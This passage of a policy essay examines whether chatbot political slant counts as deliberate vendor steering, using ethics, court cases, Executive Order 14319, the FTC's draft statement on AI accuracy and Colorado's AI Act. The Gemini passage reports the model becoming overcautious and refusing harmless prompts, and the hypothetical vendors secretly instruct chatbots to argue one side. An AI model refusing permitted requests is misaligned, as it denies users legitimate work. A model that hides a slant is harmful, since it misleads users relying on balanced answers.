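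This, together with Musk's public promises to fix particular answers, makes it likely that xAI has changed Grok's politics on purpose. The answer on trans rights adds almost no further evidence.

### Foreseeing a slant and intending it

OpenAI's position is different, because nobody has shown that it wanted the lean it measured. Whether knowing about a slant is enough to make it deliberate is an old question in ethics. Under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, it can be permissible to cause a harm one foresees even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. The act must be acceptable in itself, the harm must be neither the aim nor a means to that aim, and the good must be large enough to justify the harm. In the usual example, one bomber pilot destroys a weapons factory, knowing that the blast will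 kill people living nearby, while another kills the same number of people to terrify the rest into surrender.

If everyone near the factory had miraculously survived, the first pilot's plan would still have worked, but the second pilot's would have failed. The same test applies to vendors. If OpenAI's business would carry on as before without ChatGPT's lean, the lean is a side effect. But if a vendor keeps a lean because its subscribers or a government like hearing it, its plan depends on the lean, and the vendor intends it even if nobody there holds that political view.

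Double effect doesn't easily excuse the first vendor. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argues that a soldier who foresees civilian deaths must also try to reduce them, even at some sacrifice. By that standard, a vendor that has measured a slant must show what it did about it, not just say that it never wanted one.

Ordinary speakers don't keep intention and foresight as far apart as the doctrine does. The philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) by giving a short story to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a company's chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and does the harm, and 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally.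 The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

The chairman's attitude is identical in both stories, so how bad a side effect is seems to influence whether people call it intentional. Knobe thinks this is because moral judgement is part of how the concept of intentional action works, while some critics think people say "intentionally" because they want to blame the chairman and the question gives them no other way to do it.

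Either way, the result suggests why people keep having the same arguments about chatbots. Even if they agree on everything the vendor knew, those who think a left lean does harm will tend to call it deliberate, and those who think it harmless will tend to call it an accident. The experiment is a weaker guide to vendors that publish bias tests and say they want to reduce the bias, because Knobe's chairman says outright that he doesn't care.

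### Not looking, and not acting

A vendor might try to avoid learning that its chatbot is skewed. Courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as equal to knowing. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

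Merely failing to test for bias doesn't meet this standard. An executive would meet it by reading the Post's results, thinking they are probably right, and forbidding staff to repeat the test so that no record of the lean will exist. OpenAI's decision to leave web search out of its evaluation looks innocent by comparison, because OpenAI disclosed the gap and anyone can test web search themselves.

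Leaving a skew alone is also an omission, and people usually blame omissions less than acts. A stranger who walks past a burning house has done less wrong than an arsonist, but a vendor has more responsibility for its own chatbot than a stranger has for the house. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette in a house where he was squatting, woke to find the mattress smouldering, and went back to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire, though not on purpose, and so had a duty to act once he noticed it.

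An inherited slant is similar, since the vendor caused it by accident and then found out. But Miller was guilty of recklessness, so the comparison doesn't support a charge that the vendor intended the slant.

An omission can be fully deliberate when the person wants the result. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), the philosopher James Rachels imagines a man who goes to drown his young cousin for an inheritance, finds that the boy has slipped and is already drowning in the bath, and watches with pleasure instead of helping. He is about as bad as a murderer. Similarly, a vendor that discovers its chatbot is skewed and leaves it that way because it likes the skew is steering the chatbot deliberately, even if it never changed a prompt or a training file.

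### When leaving a skew alone deserves blame

These cases suggest that a critic has to show three things. First, the vendor had notice of the particular slant at issue, just as Miller had to wake up before he was at fault. Second, there was a workable fix, as there was for Miller, who could have called the fire brigade. A fix isn't workable if it makes the answers worse in some more important way. Third, the vendor had time to apply it. Even where there is no good fix, a vendor can warn its users, who can then allow for the slant as they do with a newspaper's opinion page. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan asks for roughly this in Schaul's report, where she says that clarity about companies' values would let people "know what we are using".

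OpenAI meets some of these conditions for blame. It had measured an asymmetry by October 2025 and had the Post's results by June 2026, and Gemini's responses showed that short, balanced answers were possible. One of the models OpenAI has released since then, GPT-6.1 Sol, still chose Democrats almost every time in October. OpenAI did publish its own evaluation, but its description of ChatGPT after the Post's report, "objective by default", may mislead users more than silence would.

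In OpenAI's defence, it found the problem in only a tiny fraction of answers in its own test, so its staff may sincerely have thought it nearly solved. Its app declines to recommend candidates, and GPT-5.5 usually covers both sides when it has room for a longer answer. The criticism is strongest for the API, where developers build products that need short answers. Even there, the criticism is that OpenAI knew of a slant and fixed it too slowly or in the wrong place.

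To call that deliberate steering, a critic would need evidence that OpenAI would have acted faster if the lean had gone the other way. The best place to look is the record of past corrections. If a company takes a day to fix every embarrassing answer that helps the right, but a year to fix equally easy ones that help the left, it is keeping its inherited slant as a matter of policy. Musk's company has the opposite record, as some of its quickest known fixes followed left-leaning answers that annoyed him.

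### Correcting a skew is a deliberate act too

A vendor that corrects a known skew is changing its chatbot's political answers on purpose, which is what the charge of steering describes. Meta did this openly. In its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, Meta said that all the leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed the training data available on the internet. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer political questions than its predecessor and spread its refusals more evenly between the sides. It also said that the model gave answers with a strong political lean at a rate comparable to Grok's and half that of Llama 3.3.

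Meta's claim is about how often Llama 4 takes a strong side, not which side it takes, so The New Republic misreads it as a boast that Meta's AI "now leans like Musk's". Stanford and Dartmouth researchers published results a month later in which Americans saw a stronger left slant in xAI's models than in any other company's except OpenAI's, so leaning like Grok would have been an unlikely way to appeal to conservatives.

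The New Republic makes a better point about motive. Meta had ended its American fact-checking programme earlier that year, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had echoed conservative complaints about censorship. Choosing Musk's chatbot as the yardstick suggests that Meta had a particular audience in mind. Anthropic faced the same pressure seven months later, when, according to Fortune, it highlighted its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified a campaign against "woke AI". By the test of the two pilots, a company that shifts its chatbot's answers to satisfy an administration intends the shift. It may not intend to favour that side, though, because it may be aiming for the middle.

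The middle is hard to find. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. A vendor that corrected towards public opinion would have its chatbot defend executions in Texas and perhaps condemn them in Norway. Giving each side equal space leads to answers like Gemini's case for conquest. Deferring to experts leaves a chatbot little to say about the death penalty, because much of that dispute is about values. Schaul reports that many scholars think neutrality is impossible for this reason. Some informed people would reject each of these methods.

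Leaving the skew alone isn't a neutral choice either. *How Chatbots became Political* argues that uncorrected systems will perpetuate discrimination and tend to leave minorities out of what they generate. For example, when Bloomberg's reporters had the image generator Stable Diffusion produce thousands of portraits of workers in 2023, people with lighter skin dominated the pictures for high-paying jobs.

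Google tried to correct for this in Gemini and failed publicly. In February 2024, users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and others found that Gemini refused requests to draw white people. Google stopped it from generating images of people within weeks of the feature's launch. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and may not want to see only one ethnicity when they ask for, say, someone walking a dog. The tuning hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He also said the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

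The variety was deliberate, as Google said. Google almost certainly didn't intend the Nazi pictures, since they embarrassed the company and served no political cause. But a careful vendor would have tried a few historical prompts before release, so the failure looks negligent. Raghavan's explanation didn't answer the critics who objected to the aim itself. They thought Google shouldn't adjust the ethnicity of people in pictures without telling users, most of whom learned of the adjustment only when it went wrong.

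A correction is easier to defend if the same rule would also correct the opposite lean. An instruction to give each side's best case passes that test, but an instruction to sound more conservative fails it. Most of the traits that Anthropic says it has trained into Claude since early 2024 pass, such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. One less even-handed trait has Claude "acknowledge and respect the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", which seems to imply that progressive viewpoints are already present and traditional ones need help. If Claude did lean left, this is a sensible correction. A progressive critic could still call it unfairly favoring conservatives, and can quote the sentence as evidence because Anthropic published it. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy would treat some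 corrections as deceiving users, so it matters a good deal whether a vendor discloses them.

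## How US federal rules separate steering from error

Since July 2025, the US federal government has tried in two texts to turn the difference between steering and error into a legal test. One sets conditions for selling language models to government agencies. The other, a proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), would treat some hidden steering as deceiving consumers. Both tests depend on the vendor's choices, but they count different ones.

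### What a developer has to intend

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. The White House budget director's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), quotes the order's two principles and tells agencies how to apply them. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them.

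Only the second principle, neutrality, mentions intent. A model that names the wrong winner of an election fails the first principle, whatever caused the mistake. A chatbot that presents only one side of the minimum-wage debate may say nothing false, so a complaint about it would usually fall under neutrality.

The word "intentionally" leaves open what the developer must intend. The second vendor in the minimum-wage example deliberately trained its chatbot on its raters' choices, which favoured a "yes", but nobody at the company was thinking about wage policy. This vendor broke the rule if a developer only has to intend the training, but not if it must also intend the partisan judgment.

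The Supreme Court dealt with similar wording in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009). The defendant had given his employer a false Social Security number that belonged to someone else, and the statute punished anyone who "knowingly" used another person's identification. The Court held that he violated the statute only if he knew the number was another person's. That ruling on a criminal statute doesn't bind an agency enforcing a contract, but it matches ordinary usage. Someone who forwards an email on purpose, without knowing it is infected, hasn't intentionally spread a virus. On this reading, a slant inherited from the training data or the raters breaks the ban only if someone chose the sources or the raters to get that slant.

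### What agencies can ask vendors

Officials can't judge intent without knowing who did what, and Vought lets them ask about every layer of the system. They must get at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling disputed evidence, and which outputs the filters restrict. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those that use matched pairs of political prompts.

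If the vendor resells another company's model, the agency can ask what the vendor added to it. The agency can also ask about any changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would cover both China's keyword rules and a US state's AI law.

The suggested questions don't specifically mention the politics of the training text or the instructions given to raters, although an agency could ask about both. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where possible. Not having them would hardly hinder an investigation into intent, since weights don't reveal anyone's motives.

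Intent matters less for the penalty than for the ban. An agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation that the agency has identified. If an agency complains about a lean that came from the training data, the vendor could answer that it encoded nothing on purpose. The agency could reply that the order also requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and that this model isn't. If the agency's reading prevails, it can terminate the contract over the vendor's refusal to fix the lean, without proving that the vendor intended it.

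The memo doesn't cover national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Its main requirements are contract terms for vendors, so it isn't clear that a ban on what developers encode would apply if government staff stopped the America.gov chatbot from answering questions about the 2020 election.

### The FTC's three-part test

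In December 2025 another executive order, 14365, directed the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) released a draft on 1 July 2026 after a 2–0 vote and took comments until the end of the month. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final version would only state how the agency intends to apply existing law, and the FTC would still have to prove each case in court or before its own judges.

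The existing law is Section 5 of the FTC Act. Since 1983, the FTC has considered a company's representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does.

For the first part, the FTC argues that AI companies have "explicitly and implicitly" promised that their systems aim for the best output possible within technical and resource limits. It cites marketing such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) replies that much of this is puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. He adds that if an implied promise isn't clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC normally needs evidence, such as a survey, that consumers inferred it.

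On the second part, the FTC cites a finding that more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. The agency needs to show only that a "significant minority" of consumers would be misled, according to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026). Sayyed objects that the 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they think developers trained the chatbots to do. Users might trust a chatbot while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The FTC concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this.

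The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but its 1983 policy calls for special caution with some implied claims. A slant in a chatbot's answers about wages would probably matter to somebody who chose it for help with a ballot, but may not matter to somebody who uses it for recipes.

The third minimum-wage vendor added an instruction to argue for higher wages. If it hid that instruction while advertising "balanced answers on every issue", the FTC would have a good case under this test, because the vendor made an express promise, readers would reasonably take the answer as balanced, and some would have used a different product if they had known. If the vendor advertised only "your thinking partner", the case would depend on the much more doubtful promise that the FTC attributes to the whole industry.

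### Whether deception requires intent

A company can violate Section 5 without meaning to deceive anyone. The FTC's draft calls motives irrelevant, and Sayyed agrees that this is settled law. Yet the draft targets deliberate design choices, not hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce because of technical limits. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a company could still be liable for misleading people about how often its model hallucinates.

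These positions are compatible because the promise that the FTC says companies have made is about what their systems aim for. A company breaks that promise only if the real aim was different, so the FTC has to show that the company deliberately steered the model, but not why it did so or that it wanted to fool anybody.

A promise about results can be false without any steering. In 2025 the FTC settled a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing on general-purpose text, it was right 53% of the time. The FTC didn't need to show that Workado wanted a bad detector. By the same reasoning, a vendor that promises politically neutral answers could be liable for a lean that its chatbot picked up from web text, if "neutral" is specific enough to test. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Comments of TechFreedom* that it is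 not specific enough. They point out that in 2004 the FTC's chairman refused to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself.

Because motives don't matter, the FTC's theory also covers steering that has nothing to do with ideology. National Law Review's examples include avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal exposure. The fourth minimum-wage vendor, whose filter deleted a paragraph on job losses to spare users' feelings, might have a problem with the FTC even though it encoded no partisan judgment. The draft exempts refusals to produce speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and limits imposed for cybersecurity, but neither exemption covers deleting an economist's warning about job losses.

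The two texts would probably treat the four vendors as follows, assuming that each advertised only that its chatbot aims for the best answer:

| Source of the one-sided answer | Order 14319's ban on encoding | FTC's steering theory |
|---|---|---|
| Free web text that happened to favour a wage rise | No breach, because nobody intended it | Probably an error |
| Raters who preferred a direct "yes" | No breach, unless someone chose the raters or guidelines for their politics | Unclear |
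| Hidden instruction to argue for higher wages | Breach | Probably deceptive |
| Filter meant to spare users upsetting news | No breach, because there was no partisan aim | Possibly deceptive |

The corpus case is harder to classify than a hallucination. The engineers could have paid for economics journals, so the gap in the training text wasn't strictly a technical limit. But the promise described by the FTC also allows for limited resources, and a small company can reasonably say it used the text it could afford. A company spending billions on computers would find that harder to argue. Even then, a poor choice of sources isn't a hidden objective.

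The instructions to the raters are harder to classify. Telling raters to reward clear and direct answers was a design choice, so the resulting slant isn't simply a technical error. But users would expect clarity to be an objective, and nobody at the company meant to promote a view on wages. The draft has no category for a deliberate choice with an unintended political result, which preference training often produces. The slant is better read as steering only once someone notices it and keeps it for its own sake. A vendor that notices the slant and still advertises balanced answers has a separate problem, because the FTC expects companies to have evidence for their claims.

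### The "historical injustices" example

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions, for instance "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) interprets this as replacing a correct answer with a different one because of the developer's agenda.

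All US senators in 1900 were white men. If a user asked who they were and the model invented several Black senators because its developer wanted to make the past look fairer, the answer would count as deception under almost any theory. Gemini's pictures of Nazi-era soldiers look similar, but Google didn't intend to misrepresent history.

A model could list the real senators and add that Southern states were preventing most Black citizens from voting, which is true and helps to explain the list. Free Press, an advocacy group unconnected with the news site The Free Press, warns in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the FTC could punish a company whose model included information about an injustice such as slavery. The example doesn't support that reading, because a true and relevant fact isn't a distortion. But in the draft the FTC also objects to companies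 that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy, and a concern for equity might well lead a developer to have the model mention the voting restrictions. The FTC should say whether it objects to adding true, relevant facts for that reason.

The example also helps little with ordinary political slant. Most one-sided answers are slanted by what they omit, and deciding which omitted facts an accurate answer would have included is much harder than checking how many senators were Black in 1900.

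The FTC also has not shown that any company does what the example describes. Sayyed notes that the draft supports its claim of secret training with only one Fox News article characterising remarks by an Anthropic employee. As he says, an agency that requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims should meet a similar standard itself.

### How openly a vendor would have to disclose

Disclosure can protect a vendor under both texts, but the FTC sets a much higher standard. Under the order, users must be able to readily see the encoded judgment, and vendors can comply by disclosing the system prompt. The third minimum-wage vendor could probably sell its chatbot to the government if users could read the instruction.

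The FTC would want a disclosure to "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible". National Law Review reports that a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and that a single notice that later disappears into the fine print probably wouldn't be either. The more an objective would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. A label above every conversation saying "This assistant argues for higher wages" should be enough. Publishing the prompt on GitHub, as xAI did, probably wouldn't be enough, because few Grok users will look there.

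A company might be unable to use such a label without condemning its own product. Sayyed and other critics argue that the First Amendment lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures, but not a confession that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, suggest requiring vendors to disclose their system prompts instead (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future*, 2026). Vendors would then release existing text without having to characterise it. This is a good remedy for steering by prompt, but it would reveal nothing about a slanted training corpus or raters recruited for their politics.

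### Is there an unaltered model to compare with?

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also argue that the draft depends on a model that doesn't exist. They say post-training always involves choices, so no stage of building a chatbot is purely factual. In their view, it makes little sense to accuse a developer of altering the model's true answer, because the model had no answer before the developer made those choices.

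This is a strong objection to the phrase "alterations to the truthful outputs" in the order that commissioned the draft. It is weaker against the deception theory, which depends on whether a product matches what its maker said about it. A company that adds sugar to a cereal it advertises as sugar-free has deceived its customers, even though no cereal is unaltered.

Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reads the draft in this narrower way. In his view, it covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' own statements. A company may make its chatbot as left-wing as it likes, so long as it doesn't promise the opposite. But he also notes how far an implied promise extends the draft's reach. If nearly every AI company has implicitly promised an unbiased chatbot, an undisclosed lean that the company put there is deceptive. The FTC rejected a similar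 argument in *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. Its staff had argued that simply selling a tractor implied that it was reasonably safe, and the commissioners replied that this theory would have almost no limits.

Szóka and colleagues doubt that Moriarty's distinction can hold in practice, because the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said the government may not "un-bias" private expression it considers biased.

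The constitutional objection depends on the evidence, and is weakest for written instructions and strongest for slant inherited from training. If a vendor promises balance but instructs the model in its prompt to argue for higher wages, an investigator can compare the promise with the prompt without deciding what a good answer about wages would be. If the only evidence is a set of answers that lean left, the investigator has to decide where the middle is, which the Court said the government may not do.

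A vendor's best argument that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's slant is that the slant expresses the company's own judgment. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether the same protection applies when a company leaves such choices to a language model, since it may be unclear that a person with free-speech rights made them. A vendor that says its raters produced the slant by accident therefore has a good answer to the charge of steering but a weaker claim to free speech. If it instead calls the slant its editorial view, it strengthens that claim but admits that the slant was deliberate.

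### Telling a mistake from a choice

Another objection is that the FTC offers no workable way to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. In a footnote, the FTC concedes that the line "may be difficult to draw" and says only that forcing a model "to prioritize a singular ideological objective over all else" crosses it. Hardly any real product does that. PPC Land adds that the draft doesn't explain where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins. Sayyed thinks it is unfair to base liability on a line that the drafters can't draw.

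The complaint about vagueness is fair, and a company might drop a lawful design because it can't afford an investigation. But courts often have to decide whether someone acted on purpose. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing* (1977), the Supreme Court listed evidence that can reveal a hidden discriminatory purpose: the background to a decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. Most of these apply well to chatbots. Musk's complaint about an answer on political violence, followed within weeks by an instruction to distrust the media, is a revealing sequence of events. An edit that bypassed review at 3:15 a.m. is a departure from procedure. Outsiders rarely see the messages and drafts that would settle such cases, but the FTC can demand them.

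The larger danger is that officials will look for intent only in companies they dislike. Sayyed points out that all the draft's examples concern left-wing aims. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF list the Grok episodes of 2025, which fit the theory unusually well, and say the FTC has never acted against xAI over them.

### Intent, effect and Colorado's AI Act

Some rules in discrimination law avoid the search for intent by looking at effects, but the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a woman challenged a Massachusetts law that put veterans first for civil-service jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and legislators knew the law would disadvantage women. The Supreme Court upheld it because intent means choosing something "because of" its harmful effect, not merely "in spite of" it. If "intentionally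 encode" has the same meaning, a vendor that knows its chatbot leans one way and tolerates it doesn't break the order's ban.

Federal employment law can also prohibit a practice because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to job performance. The Supreme Court held them unlawful without finding any intent to discriminate. Under the current version of this rule, called disparate impact, a worker must first show that a practice has an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

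A similar rule for political slant would cover slant that comes from the training corpus or the raters, without requiring proof of the vendor's intent. A critic would show a measured lean, the vendor would argue that accuracy requires it, and the critic could point to a model that is just as accurate and leans less. But while an employment court can count who got the jobs, no comparable count shows how often a chatbot should support a higher minimum wage, and a government that enforced its own number would conflict with *Moody*.

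Colorado applied the effects approach to AI in 2024, though not to political answers. Its AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact, by systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending. According to PPC Land, xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law itself forced developers to discriminate. Within days, a federal court had stopped the state from enforcing it. Colorado replaced the law in May with one that takes effect in January 2027. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the new law requires documentation and notices to consumers, and divides fault between developers and users of AI when someone sues under existing discrimination law. The FTC thinks the new law still "poses many of the same concerns".

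In a hypothetical case that illustrates the FTC's concern, a lender's AI system approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. The developer fears a lawsuit and adjusts the system to raise the second figure to 55%, but still advertises the most accurate predictions available. In the FTC's view, the developer has deceived the lender, and complying with state law does not excuse the deception.

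Sayyed replies that the developer can tell the lender about the adjustment. The developer would then comply with both laws, so there is no reason for the federal law to override the state law. That seems right, at least when the customer is a lender who reads the documentation.

Whether the adjustment makes the system less accurate depends on what caused the gap. If the training data included few borrowers from the second group, the system may have underrated them, and correcting this would improve its predictions. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, gives the example of facial recognition, which needs fine-tuning to work equally well on Black and white faces. If the second group does default more often, perhaps because its members earn less, evening out the approvals would make the system somewhat less accurate. The FTC's concern is reasonable only in that case.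 In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, consumer lawyers at NCLC more broadly accuse the FTC of treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy.

Free Press defends the effects approach by arguing that most discriminatory systems aren't designed to discriminate but reflect their data and their makers' choices. The same is true of most political slant, and a rule based on intent gives vendors little incentive to correct it. A developer that corrects an inherited skew has made a deliberate change, which an investigator could find and which the developer may have to explain to every user. Leaving the skew alone carries less legal risk, unless the developer has promised neutral results or a federal customer complains.
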